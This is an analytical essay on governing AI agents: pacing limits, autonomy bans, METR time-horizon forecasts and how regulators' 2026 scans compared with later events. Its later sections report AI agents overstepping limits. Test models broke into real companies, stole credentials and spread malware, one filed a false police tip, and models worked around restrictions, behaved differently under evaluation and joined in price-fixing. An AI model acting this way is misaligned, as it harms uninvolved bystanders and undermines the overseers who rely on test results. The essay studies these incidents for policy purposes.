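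Kaplan also considers the measure easy to game, because a developer could change its training to make the loss look worse without making the model less capable. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example. A model that never produces the letter Z could still be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite, because it would give every token containing a Z a probability of zero, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. An auditor would notice that trick at once, but might miss a subtler one without reading the developer's training code and data.

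Even honest developers would get figures that are hard to compare. Davidmanheim explains that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose two models predict a sentence equally well, with a total loss of 12, but one company splits it into 10 tokens and the other into 15. Their losses per token are 1.2 and 0.8, so a rule against losses below 1.0 would stop only the second. A simple solution is to divide the total loss by the number of characters instead. Larsen and colleagues also think that a third party could easily prepare a shared set of test texts.

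Kaplan also objects that a limit on pretraining would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely than pretraining to produce models that behave in ways people didn't intend. Anthropic's models practise in thousands of environments, and the company has evidence that flaws in some of these environments contributed to recent incidents.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov found that capability among open-weight models with the same perplexity rose about half as fast as it did among the best open-weight models overall. If leading private models behave the same way, which Ivanov calls far from given, a limit on loss could at most halve the speed of AI progress. The real effect might be smaller, since developers who could no longer improve pretraining would put more effort into everything else.

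Kaplan would keep loss as one measure and add a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. These additions are closer to what people fear, but they require the evaluations that Pachocki had hoped to rely on less.

Anthropic has adopted a limit that doesn't depend on measuring a model's abilities. Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a 14-day wait before the company uses a new frontier model to improve later ones. He also delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment. A waiting period is hard to game, but it ends after 14 days even if no one has found out what the model can do.

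None of these limits covers the permissions a deployer adds, so a model well below any threshold can still empty every bank account the cabinet firm connects it to.

### Lost benefits, vague levels and rivals

Every limit has drawbacks, including the expense of human approval. If the hinge agent saves £50 an order and the manager spends £4 of her time approving the payment, the firm keeps £46. If she has to approve each of fifteen steps, the firm loses £10 an order and would do better to order by telephone. Supporters of limits can reply that this is a reason to choose the restricted acts carefully. A second drawback is harder to avoid. People learn how agents fail partly by using them, so a strict ban can prevent anyone from gathering the evidence that would justify lifting it. Small, closely supervised trials would provide some of that evidence, though probably not about rare failures or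 about what happens when thousands of agents interact.

Limits on development can also cause problems later. Larsen and colleagues warn that under a cap on perplexity, researchers would keep discovering better training methods that nobody was allowed to use. If the cap were lifted, or one company broke it, capability could jump to nearly where it would have been without the cap. Thieves could also steal the unused methods in the meantime. Larsen and colleagues still favour the cap because the delay gives people time to prepare, and the jump does net harm only if its damage outweighs the benefit of that time. They would also prefer to restrict the search for better methods.

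Vagueness is a more serious problem for a ban on a level of autonomy. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have not agreed on the levels. On their scale, the hinge agent is normally a multi-step agent, one level below the top. If it writes and runs a ten-line program to compare two price lists, it matches the table's description of a fully autonomous agent, even though the program only does arithmetic. An agent that writes no code but can spend the firm's entire savings would still be allowed. The words "beyond predefined constraints" keep the price-comparison program outside the ban if the firm confines it to a closed environment. But a regulator then has to decide which constraints are good enough, and the ban depends more on the agent's permissions than on its level.

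A ban on specific acts without approval is easier to write than a ban on autonomous action, because "pay a new supplier" is clearer than "act autonomously". Requiring approval for all irreversible acts is harder, because a sent email is irreversible and few people would want to approve every one. A regulator would have to list the acts that matter, which takes the same foresight as Salfeld-Nebgen's evidence checks.

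Developers that limit their agents' autonomy may lose ground to rivals that do not. Constantin reports that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from a closed training environment, and that it did so "at a real competitive cost". Altman and Brockman conclude that developers need shared rules so that the careful ones don't fall behind. Someone must also judge compliance with those rules, and Larsen and colleagues would want a reasonable third party to do it. Altman has also asked countries, through the UN Security Council, to adopt common standards for the most advanced AI.

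Competition from rivals matters much less for a limit on what agents may do than for a limit on training. A cabinet maker that requires approval before its agent uses a new supplier falls a few minutes behind a competitor that doesn't, but will probably lose less money to fraud. A government can also impose such a rule on every business in its territory, including those whose agents run on models from abroad. A limit on training has to bind the developers, and it would not affect capable models that people have already downloaded.

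## How well agent capabilities have been forecast

If a regulator starts drafting rules on AI agents today and takes two years, the rules will apply to agents that nobody has built yet. Supporters of scanning need some idea of what those agents will be able to do so they can choose which futures to prepare for. Supporters of limits need one too, because a conditional commitment helps only if the safeguards are ready when a model crosses the threshold. Forecasters have been making predictions about AI for several years, and enough of the target dates have passed to check how accurate those predictions were.

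### How METR measures a time horizon

Many recent forecasts about agents use the time horizon, a measure from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. An agent's time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) proposed the measure because it was unclear what scores on benchmarks, the standard tests of AI models, meant for real work.

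METR has to time people on its tasks before it can measure AI agents' time horizons. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes hiring professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average. They work as fast as they can on self-contained tasks that a program can score. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so a task that one person finished in two hours and another in eight counts as a four-hour task. Where it has no reliable times, it mostly uses an expert's estimate.

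The agent then attempts every task several times. METR looks for runs in which the agent got the score without really doing the work, and rescores them. Finally it fits a curve to the results, using a formula that METR sets out in a review of its own method:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here p is the probability that the agent succeeds, t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the time horizon, and β determines how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. METR fits h and β to the agent's successes and failures. When t equals h, the exponent is zero, so p is one half.

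Suppose an agent has a horizon of 12 hours and a β of 0.6. The formula then gives these predictions:

| Time a person needs | Chance that the agent succeeds |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 82% |
| 4 hours | 66% |
| 12 hours | 50% |
| 48 hours | 30% |

To succeed four times in five, this agent would have to stick to tasks of about 70 minutes.

Many people misunderstand the term "time horizon", which refers to how long tasks take a person, not how long an agent can work alone. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate at an agent's time horizon is an average, and the agent's chances vary between tasks of that length. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

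The 50 per cent horizon is statistically convenient, but regulators will find it hard to use because the success rate that matters depends on who is using the agent. A cabinet firm wouldn't give the hinge order to an agent that fails half the time. It would need to know the horizon for 99 per cent success, which METR doesn't report because estimating it would take many more tasks, most of them very short. An attacker can accept a much lower success rate. If an agent has a one-in-ten chance of breaking into a network and the attacker can try 20 times, the chance of at least one success is 88 per cent, assuming the attempts are independent. GPT-5's results suggest that an agent that fails once will often fail again, so the true figure would be lower. Even so, an agent can become dangerous on a task well before it is reliable enough to be useful.

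### What the doubling times imply over two years

In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* increased the number of test tasks from 170 to 228 and gave new time horizon estimates for 14 models. The longest horizon has doubled about every 196 days since the record began in 2019, and about every 131 days since 2023.

Over a two-year process (730 days), horizons would grow by a factor of 2^(730/196), or about 13, at the slower rate. At the faster rate, they would grow by a factor of 2^(730/131), or about 48. The table applies these rates to Claude Opus 4.5, whose horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes was the longest in the January estimates.

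| Period used for the trend | Doubling time | Growth in two years | Horizon two years after Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 onwards | 196 days | 13-fold | 70 hours |
| 2023 onwards | 131 days | 48-fold | 250 hours |
| 2024 onwards | 89 days | 300-fold | 1,600 hours |

A regulator using the first row would expect agents that can handle nearly two weeks of a person's work, while one using the second would expect more than six weeks. Regulators cannot tell from METR's data which row to use. Each rate is also uncertain. METR's error range for the 131-day doubling time is 107 to 161 days, which corresponds to 113-fold to 23-fold growth. The estimate also depends on the test tasks. With its old set, METR put the doubling time since 2023 at 165 days, which implies 21-fold growth.

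If growth is exponential, a modest error in the growth rate leads to a huge error in forecasting what agents can do on a given date, but only a modest error in forecasting when they will reach a given level. To get from 5 hours 20 minutes to a 40-hour working week, horizons have to double about 2.9 times. That takes 570 days at the slower rate and 381 at the faster one, a difference of about six months. It would therefore be much easier for a regulator to prepare a rule for agents that can do a week's work, accepting that it may be needed half a year early, than to write one now for the agents of 2028.

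Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's next large update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, in November 2026. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. For a year after Opus 4.5, the 131-day trend gives a horizon of 37 hours and the 196-day trend gives 19, so the faster trend came close to a working week. METR had added new tasks in the meantime, so the match is less exact than these figures suggest. The latest doubling time in the update is 3.6 months, which would mean 100-fold growth in two years.

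### Forecasts that have come due

Extending a trend line is the simplest way to forecast. Several groups have asked people to improve on this using their judgement, then checked the accuracy of their forecasts.

In mid-2022, before the release of ChatGPT, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Some were experts in fields such as AI, climate change and nuclear war. Others were "superforecasters", people with a proven record of accurate predictions on many subjects. They had incentives to be accurate and to argue persuasively. By mid-2025, events had settled 38 of the shorter-term questions. The experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall, and much more accurate than educated members of the public. But both groups underestimated progress in AI and overestimated progress in climate technology.

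The superforecasters had general skill and the experts knew the field, but both groups erred in the same direction, so hiring better forecasters may not solve the problem. The tournament covered about three years, close to the time it takes to pass a major law.

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys AI scientists, economists, people in industry, policy researchers and superforecasters every month for its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* covers the fourth survey, from late 2025. The median expert expected the best model to solve 14 per cent of the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems, in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 per cent soon after the survey closed, about five years early.

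That miss is less dramatic than it sounds. A reader of the institute's post pointed out that the problem set had only 15 problems, so 33 per cent meant solving five. When the panel answered, the top four models had solved one problem each, covering three different problems in total. Forecasters can extrapolate little from a score so close to zero, and a couple of lucky solutions can change it a lot. The median also obscures disagreement, since a quarter of the superforecasters expected at least 60 per cent by 2030. A regulator who saw only the median would have missed these higher forecasts, which now look better.

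Forecasters have done well over shorter periods. The AI Futures Project, a research group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, surveyed 413 people on how AI would progress in 2025. Its *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* compares the median answers with what happened. The median answers were about right on benchmark scores, too low on AI companies' revenue growth, and too high on how much the public would come to care about AI. Scores on Cybench, a test of cybersecurity skills that matters more to regulators than most benchmarks, rose faster than the group expected.

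The error on revenue may be the most important for governance. Revenue is a rough measure of how many people and firms pay to use AI, and adoption is one of the two axes in the ICO's scenarios. A regulator who relied on this survey would have had a fair idea of what models could do by the end of 2025, but would probably have underestimated how widely they were used.

The survey also gives a reason not to infer long-term accuracy from one year of good forecasts. The median participant expected AI to surpass people at every cognitive task by 2030, and the AI Futures Project remarks that accurate benchmark forecasts would naively suggest that this is on track. But participants who expected it later than 2030 did about as well on the 2025 questions, so accuracy on those questions doesn't help us judge which group is right about the next decade.

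Forecasts have erred in both directions. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) recalls finding it plausible that agents would reach an eight-hour horizon by August 2025. METR estimated the horizon of GPT-5, released that month, at about two and a quarter hours. Horizons had been doubling about every 135 days that year, around 50 per cent faster than the historical rate, but without the large jump ryan_greenblatt had thought possible.

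The clearest recent example is a forecast by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who has since joined METR. On 14 January 2026 she predicted the longest horizon METR would measure by the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, with a 20 per cent chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20 per cent chance of more than about 40. In February, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours. In March, Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her forecast already felt much too conservative, because agents had reached half her median within weeks and ten months of the year remained. She now guessed that the true horizon would be over 100 hours by December.

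By November the horizon was about 40 hours. This was far above the forecaster's January median, though at the edge of the range she had given, and less than half of her revised guess. Her January forecast was better than the one she made after the surprise. METR's own staff had also thought a horizon this long unlikely. In a rough poll in late 2025, about ten of them gave an average probability of 29 per cent to a horizon above 32 hours by the end of 2026, provided METR could still measure one.

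Forecasts that growth in time horizons would slow have not come true so far. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post from early 2026, put growth at about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. It predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a large share of spending on computing power and developers could no longer increase it so quickly. The current doubling time of 3.6 months still amounts to tenfold growth a year. The forecast has another year to run, and its reasoning is sound enough that a regulator shouldn't assume the current pace will last until 2028.

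### Too few long tasks

Cotra's 12-hour figure for Opus 4.6 had a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. That range runs from about the previous model's horizon to more than a working week.

The range is so wide because METR is running out of tasks that the best agents fail. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the January set take a person eight hours or more, and none takes more than 30 hours. METR had timed people on five of those 31 and estimated the times for the rest. Cotra counts 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. With so few failures, many different curves fit the results almost equally well. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes even the enlarged set as nearly saturated, and since May METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

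Small decisions in the analysis can then change the estimate a lot. METR found that Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 12 hours to just over 7 when it excluded publicly available tasks. Anthropic said that it had not trained on those tasks, and METR suspects that the model is good at the kind of optimisation problem that several of them contain. Counting every task shorter than 15 minutes as a success also lowered the horizon, to 9 hours, even though this change should make the model look better. Failures on very easy tasks flatten the curve of success against task length, which pushes the 50 per cent point further out. Without those failures the curve is steeper, and the horizon for 80 per cent success almost doubles.

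Estimates of how long the tasks take humans are also uncertain. METR calculates that 80% of expert estimates are within a factor of four of the true time, so a task listed at 16 hours might take four hours. The longest estimates are probably too high, because the most extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated.

These problems affect the length of the time horizon much more than its growth rate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked the calculation to allow for uncertain human times and failed human attempts. A plausible systematic error could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short, but the doubling time never changed by as much as 10 per cent. If the people METR timed were all twice as slow as a typical professional, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the time between doublings would stay the same.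 ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR had given the harder tasks to more skilled people, which would also affect the doubling time.

A regulator can tolerate an error of a factor of 2.3, which amounts to 1.2 doublings, or about five months at the 131-day rate. The error matters more for a rule that applies only above a stated horizon, because a developer could dispute for months whether its model had reached that horizon.

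Each doubling of the time horizon may not be an equal gain in capability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time, and found that tasks that take a person 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. An improvement from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold. METR puts GPT-4, from 2023, at under 4 minutes and Claude Sonnet 3.7, from early 2025, at an hour, so progress over those two years covered the easier range. This may explain some of the acceleration since 2023, but horizons have kept growing quickly beyond that range, which suggests that it explains only part of the speed.

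METR's November update added longer tasks, which raised the upper limit of what its tests can measure. Faisal reports that the figures for how long the new tasks take humans are mostly estimates. This is hard to avoid, because paying several professionals to spend weeks on each task would be slow and expensive.

Cotra doubts that the measure will still make sense at that length. Several people can't usefully split an hour of debugging, but a team can divide a month-long software project into smaller pieces and work on them in parallel. If agents can reliably do 80-hour tasks, a group of them, with one planning and assigning the work, might make progress on a project of any size. Cotra thinks this probably won't work fully, because dividing up a six-month project well enough could take two months. But if it works for even some kinds of project, a single agent's time horizon will understate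 what a firm can do with a hundred agents.

### Test tasks and ordinary work

METR's tasks have clear instructions and answers that a program can check, which ordinary work often lacks. METR says that a two-hour task in its set is one that a new employee or freelancer could do in two hours, and that someone who already knew the project would need less time. It found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and expects time horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

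Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used data that OpenAI and Google had published about work inside their own companies to estimate their models' horizons at 80 per cent success. He calculated about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google. Estimates for the same models based on METR's chart were 33 and 41 times as long, and he found that the gap was growing.

The comparison has weaknesses. Naam inferred the models' horizons from a general index of AI capability rather than using METR's own measurements. Some of the tasks that employees gave their agents may also have been impossible, as Naam acknowledges. If 15 per cent were, an agent would have to succeed at 94 per cent of the others to reach 80 per cent overall, which it can do only on very short tasks. This probably accounts for some of the gap, but a factor of 30 or 40 is large, and OpenAI has conceded that its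 models do worse on the tasks its employees assign than on METR's original set.

Other tests support Naam's general point. The research group Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its staff's work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, though two of them lead its capability index. In November METR asked models to design AI evaluations that it could use in its research, and its staff judged none of them good enough. Claude Opus 5.5 came closest, rated "borderline above the bar". A year earlier, every model had been clearly below the bar.

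The kind of work also affects how fast agents improve. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress had sped up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. These fields suit reinforcement learning because developers can check answers automatically. Progress may not have sped up in fields where answers are harder to check.

A regulator should therefore be wary of applying METR's trend to its own field without looking at how people there check results. In the hinge order, software can verify at once which supplier is cheapest, so agents will probably improve quickly at finding low prices. An agent has to use judgement to predict whether a supplier will still be reliable in two years, and the firm won't know until then whether it judged well. The time horizon is even less useful to financial regulators and hospital inspectors, because METR's tasks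 include hardly any of the work they supervise.

### Ability and conduct

A time horizon measures whether an agent can complete a task, not whether it will stay within its permissions while doing so. The hinge agent might never read the directors' email to find out how much the firm will pay, even if it is able to.

The rate at which models overstep their limits in tests has changed abruptly from one model to the next. Prompted partly by a real incident, OpenAI built a test of what a model does when a task is difficult or impossible. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the older GPT-5.6 Sol, run without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, went beyond its authorised target in 48 per cent of cases, while GPT-6 Astra never did. In one of Anthropic's own tests, Claude Mythos 5 used credentials or files that were out of bounds in 39 per cent of scenarios, compared with 3.3 per cent for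 Opus 5.5 and 3.1 per cent for Mythos 5.2.

No trend line fits these figures. The rate fell from 39 to 3.3 per cent, and another fall of the same proportion would have put Mythos 5.2 at about 0.3 per cent, a tenth of its actual rate. A forecaster who had seen only the Mythos 5 result might have expected more capable models to break more rules.

Agents' abilities are easier to forecast than their conduct because ability grows through advances that accumulate, such as more computing power and better training methods. Many companies contribute to these advances, so one company's mistake hardly affects the overall trend. Conduct depends much more on what a particular developer rewarded during a particular round of training. A model that earned high scores in training by working around a restriction may do the same at work, and the developer may correct this in the next version or introduce a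 new fault. To forecast conduct two years ahead, a regulator would have to predict training decisions that the developer hasn't made yet.

A model that never breaks a rule in 300 independent trials could still have a true violation rate as high as 1 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. If firms together gave that model 100,000 tasks a month, a 1 per cent rate would mean 1,000 violations a month. Better agents also get longer tasks and wider permissions, so each violation can do more damage even if the rate stays the same.

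Test results are even harder to interpret when a model may recognise that it is being tested. Suppose a model breaks its limits in 10 per cent of real tasks but only 1 per cent of those it recognises as tests, and it recognises four tests in five. Its measured rate would be 2.8 per cent, less than a third of the rate its users experience. If the next version recognised every test, the measured rate would fall to 1 per cent even if the model's behaviour on real tasks did not change.

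## What the scans of early 2026 foresaw and missed

The two official British studies of AI agents, the ICO's four scenarios (January 2026) and the DRCF's foresight paper (31 March), appeared shortly before the conduct of agents became news. By the end of September, four of the largest AI developers had confirmed that their agents had got into other organisations' computer systems during tests. Neither paper contains dated predictions, so we can't score them as forecasts. But regulators scan to decide where to direct their attention, so we can check whether the two papers covered the kinds of events that happened in 2026.

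### Agents in ordinary use

The DRCF's plainest claims were about the present. It wrote that most agents in use needed close supervision and handled only a few steps, such as those in an expense claim, and that higher levels of autonomy were still mostly theoretical. It had seen some evidence that agents were improving fast. On GAIA, a test of everyday tasks that require tools, people scored 92 per cent in the original study and GPT-4 with plugins scored 15 per cent. By March 2026 several agents scored in the mid-to-high 80s. The DRCF advised caution about these scores, because developers who attempt the same test repeatedly can learn to do well at it without their agents improving at anything else.

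The claim held up for ordinary businesses, since Reid and colleagues found that most companies were still cautious with agents in mid-2026. It was less useful for predicting where trouble would start, because it described most agents and left out the unusual ones. In the break-ins that Anthropic disclosed, each run lasted between roughly 10 and 34 hours, and nobody was watching the logs in real time. Developers were already giving their own agents long jobs with little supervision.

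Those agents also did not need a high level of autonomy to do damage. Most of those in the 2026 incidents were roughly what the DRCF calls operators. Someone had given them a task, and they kept working on it.

The ICO's scenarios describe a period that starts in 2028, but 2026 already resembles one of them, "agents in waiting", in which agents are capable but adoption is low. METR's longest time horizon rose from about five hours in January to about 40 in November, while most firms remained cautious. In that scenario, the ICO expected research laboratories and technology companies to be the heaviest users, and failures to be rare but to attract a lot of press. Both expectations fit 2026, but the ICO also expected the harm to come from people misusing agents that worked well, which doesn't fit.

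### Break-ins during safety tests

OpenAI was the first to disclose a break-in, announcing on 21 July that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and entered Hugging Face's systems. Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own test runs in which a model might have reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports three incidents in six of those runs, or about one run in 23,500.

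All three began as a standard exercise in which a tester gives a model a fictional scenario and asks it to break into a machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic's instructions said that the model had no internet access, but it did, because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that had built the exercises. The models also ran without the safeguards that block misuse in Anthropic's released products, because the exercises were meant to measure everything the models could do.

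In the first incident, the fictional target shared its name with a real company. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real one in four runs, took credentials, and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In the second, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public repository, where it stayed for about an hour. Fifteen real systems installed it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to get further into the company's systems. In the third, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 possible targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after its reasoning identified the company as real. By the time it published, Anthropic had made contact with two of the three organisations, neither of which had noticed anything.

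The first search had missed some runs. In August Anthropic found a fourth incident among them, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems in January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. The break-in happened the same month the ICO published its scenarios and two months before the DRCF's paper, but nobody knew about it then, including the company running the agent.

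In July Anthropic thought the incidents were closer to an operational failure, because the models had believed, "arguably reasonably", that they were in a simulation. It withdrew that explanation on 9 September, after rerunning the Mythos 5 incident from various points with altered evidence. When the evidence that the systems were real became clearer, the model mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of the model, shown the same outputs without the preceding history, were much more likely to read them as signs of a real system.

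Anthropic concluded that the model had acted recklessly and that its reasoning had been biased towards whatever allowed the task to continue. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and two newer models about 30 per cent. Anthropic's pre-release checks had not predicted misconduct this serious.

Other organisations had similar incidents. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions that on 4 August the UK AI Security Institute reported unauthorised actions by Mythos 5 on the live internet, which the institute had deliberately given it access to. Meta confirmed an incident in August, which CNN covered in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026). In September, the Indian Express published *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by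 Google's AI* (2026), about a case that Google confirmed.

### The false tip to Philadelphia police

The next disclosure was less severe but closer to what ordinary agents do. On 9 October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described four kinds of behaviour on real websites. Claude had exploited a basic flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form it should not have, worked around a restriction to reach data behind a token or a fee, and used link shorteners to get around limits on its web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal.

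On 18 July, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and then carry them out. On a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, the model submitted a form suggesting that it might have information about a case. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police learned of this only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. They then found the tip in their records, marked as spam and never forwarded to police. The department replied that unsolved cases involve "real victims, grieving families". Anthropic responded by cutting web access in all internal tests (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*).

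Haiku 4.5 is a small, inexpensive model that was nine months old in July, and filling in a web form takes no special ability. The spam label prevented any harm to the investigation. If the form had reached a detective, it would have harmed people who had never heard of the test.

### What was foreseen, and in what sense

A warning can be right about the kind of event but wrong about when or where it will happen, or to whom. The table separates these for the main risks in the two papers.

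| Warning | Kind of event | Timing | Place | Who was harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents bypass technical constraints (DRCF) | Foreseen | Missed: expected of more capable agents in future, but one case dates from January | Missed: developers' tests | Missed: companies that had nothing to do with the agent |
| Agents mishandle credentials and data (DRCF) | Mostly foreseen | Foreseen as a current risk | Missed: developers' tests | Partly foreseen: people and firms whose data agents can reach |
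| Errors spread from agent to agent (DRCF) | No clear case in Anthropic's reports | Open | Open | Open |
| Agents collude on prices (DRCF) | Foreseen, and seen again in a test | Open | As described: only in simulations | Nobody so far |
| Agents generate false information and strain public services (ICO) | Partly foreseen: one false tip, not a flood | Missed: expected once agents were everywhere | Missed: a developer's test | Partly foreseen: a public service, though not the police |

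The DRCF warns in a single sentence that, without safeguards, more capable agents might act on their own and bypass "technical constraints and governance mechanisms". It raises this as a question of who would be responsible under existing law, then moves straight on to the ownership of blended datasets. It does not mention that bypassing constraints could mean breaking into a stranger's database.

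The paper's main example involving credentials is an agent that manages an inbox and sends passwords or confidential emails to the wrong person. In July, the agents took other people's credentials instead. A later passage comes much closer, warning that agents might exploit weak access controls and extract sensitive data without permission. But most of the DRCF's discussion of cybersecurity is about malicious people, who might hijack an agent with hidden instructions or use one to launch several attacks on a firm at once. The incidents Anthropic disclosed involved nobody with bad intentions.

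Errors spreading between agents may yet become a serious problem, but the 2026 disclosures offer little evidence that they will. Each of Anthropic's four break-ins involved a single copy of a model that never coordinated with other agents. The malicious software did spread to 15 systems, but through ordinary software distribution. The examples that firms gave the DRCF were not much stronger. One of them, Moffatt's dispute with Air Canada, arose from one chatbot's mistake.

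The claim about collusion has the best experimental support and the least real-world evidence. The DRCF collected studies, all of them controlled experiments or simulations, in which agents set prices, bid for contracts or traded in financial markets. The agents kept prices above the competitive level even when random noise made the market harder to read. Agents that chose how much to sell rather than what to charge divided the market among themselves.

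That was still true of the evidence Anthropic added in September. In a simulated business test, Claude Fable 5 took part in price-fixing and justified it in its reasoning, although it had earlier described the practice as unethical. No case is known in a real market, but that is only weak evidence that none exists. Suppose the agents of two hinge suppliers both settle on 12p a hinge, when competition would have brought the price down to 10p. The cabinet firm sees two similar quotes and buys from one of them. To prove collusion, an authority would first have to rule out a rise in the price of steel as the reason for the higher quotes.

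### No axis for conduct

The ICO's grid, which the DRCF reused, had no separate axis for how agents behave. The ICO counted alignment, the degree to which an agent does what people intend, as part of capability, so none of the four scenarios describes a world of agents that, like Mythos 5, are highly capable but behave badly.

This probably affected what the regulators discussed, but it cannot explain everything. The DRCF used the grid and still wrote the sentence about bypassing constraints, so the axes didn't stop people from having the idea, though they may have stopped them from exploring it at length. Specialists went through four futures in their workshop, none of which would have led them to ask what happens if highly capable agents ignore their limits.

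The missing axis also does not explain the false tip, because the ICO's low-capability scenarios are about unsophisticated agents that make mistakes.

Adding conduct as a third axis would have doubled the number of scenarios to eight, which is a lot for one workshop. An easier change would be to keep the four and ask what would follow in each if agents often broke their rules. In "agents in waiting", that question leads quickly to research laboratories, because the ICO had already placed the most capable agents there.

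### The regulators' remits

Both papers covered only what their authors regulate. The break-ins were only partly outside that remit. Unauthorised access to a database of user records is a data protection matter if the records describe people in the UK, and the ICO made enquiries in the autumn.

Remits better explain who is missing from the papers, which mostly cover risks to consumers who use an agent, people whose data a deployer holds, and competitors in the same market. The security company whose credentials Mythos 5 took was none of these, and neither it nor the Philadelphia police had chosen to deal with an agent. A police force or a computer-crime unit would probably have started with such bystanders, since most burglary victims have no prior relationship with the burglar.

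The DRCF looked for synergy and friction between its four regulators, which made this gap harder to see. A harm that falls to none of them causes neither, so it could easily have gone unmentioned even if someone in the workshop had thought of it.

### Harm before deployment

The best explanation is that both papers looked for harm after deployment. The ICO uses adoption to gauge how often agents will come to its attention, so its paper hardly covers agents that no customer uses. But the break-ins at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all happened during tests, and the incidents Anthropic disclosed in October happened during evaluations or its own internal work.

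The DRCF discussed testing as a way to make agents safer. Firms that answered its call for input recommended stronger testing, including simulated attacks. The exercises that went wrong were similar tests, which developers had also assumed were harmless. In July Anthropic admitted that an entirely fictional exercise "may appear to be low-risk", and wrote that it would have to change how it thinks about such threats.

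Most of the harm may not occur in testing, because the cases we know about partly reflect where people searched. Developers keep full transcripts of what their agents do, and Anthropic searched hundreds of millions of them. Few deployers could do the same. If the hinge agent got into a supplier's stock system to check availability, the cabinet firm might never look and the supplier might never notice, just as the organisations in July did not.

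However, cybersecurity testers remove the safeguards that would stop a model from attacking a target and then tell it to attack, so their tests should produce more break-ins than a task like buying hinges. Anthropic considers this behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. That seems right for attacks on strangers' databases, but less so for working around a restriction, which is milder and requires only a difficult task and an agent that keeps trying.

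### Warnings published elsewhere

A regulator could have learned about the conduct problem from other documents. On 11 February 2026, seven weeks before the DRCF's paper, Anthropic published a report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage people's work. According to NDTV, the report found that the model had sent emails without permission and taken risky actions during coding tasks without human approval. Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) added that the model seemed more willing than earlier ones to manipulate or deceive other participants when told to pursue one narrow objective. Anthropic called the overall risk very low but not negligible.

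Anthropic had reported similar findings earlier. It put models from several developers into simulated companies and found that some would resort to blackmail or corporate espionage. The DRCF cited Mitchell and colleagues' paper against fully autonomous agents, so its staff were reading some of the relevant research. A footnote shows they were still consulting news pages on 12 March, a month after the February report.

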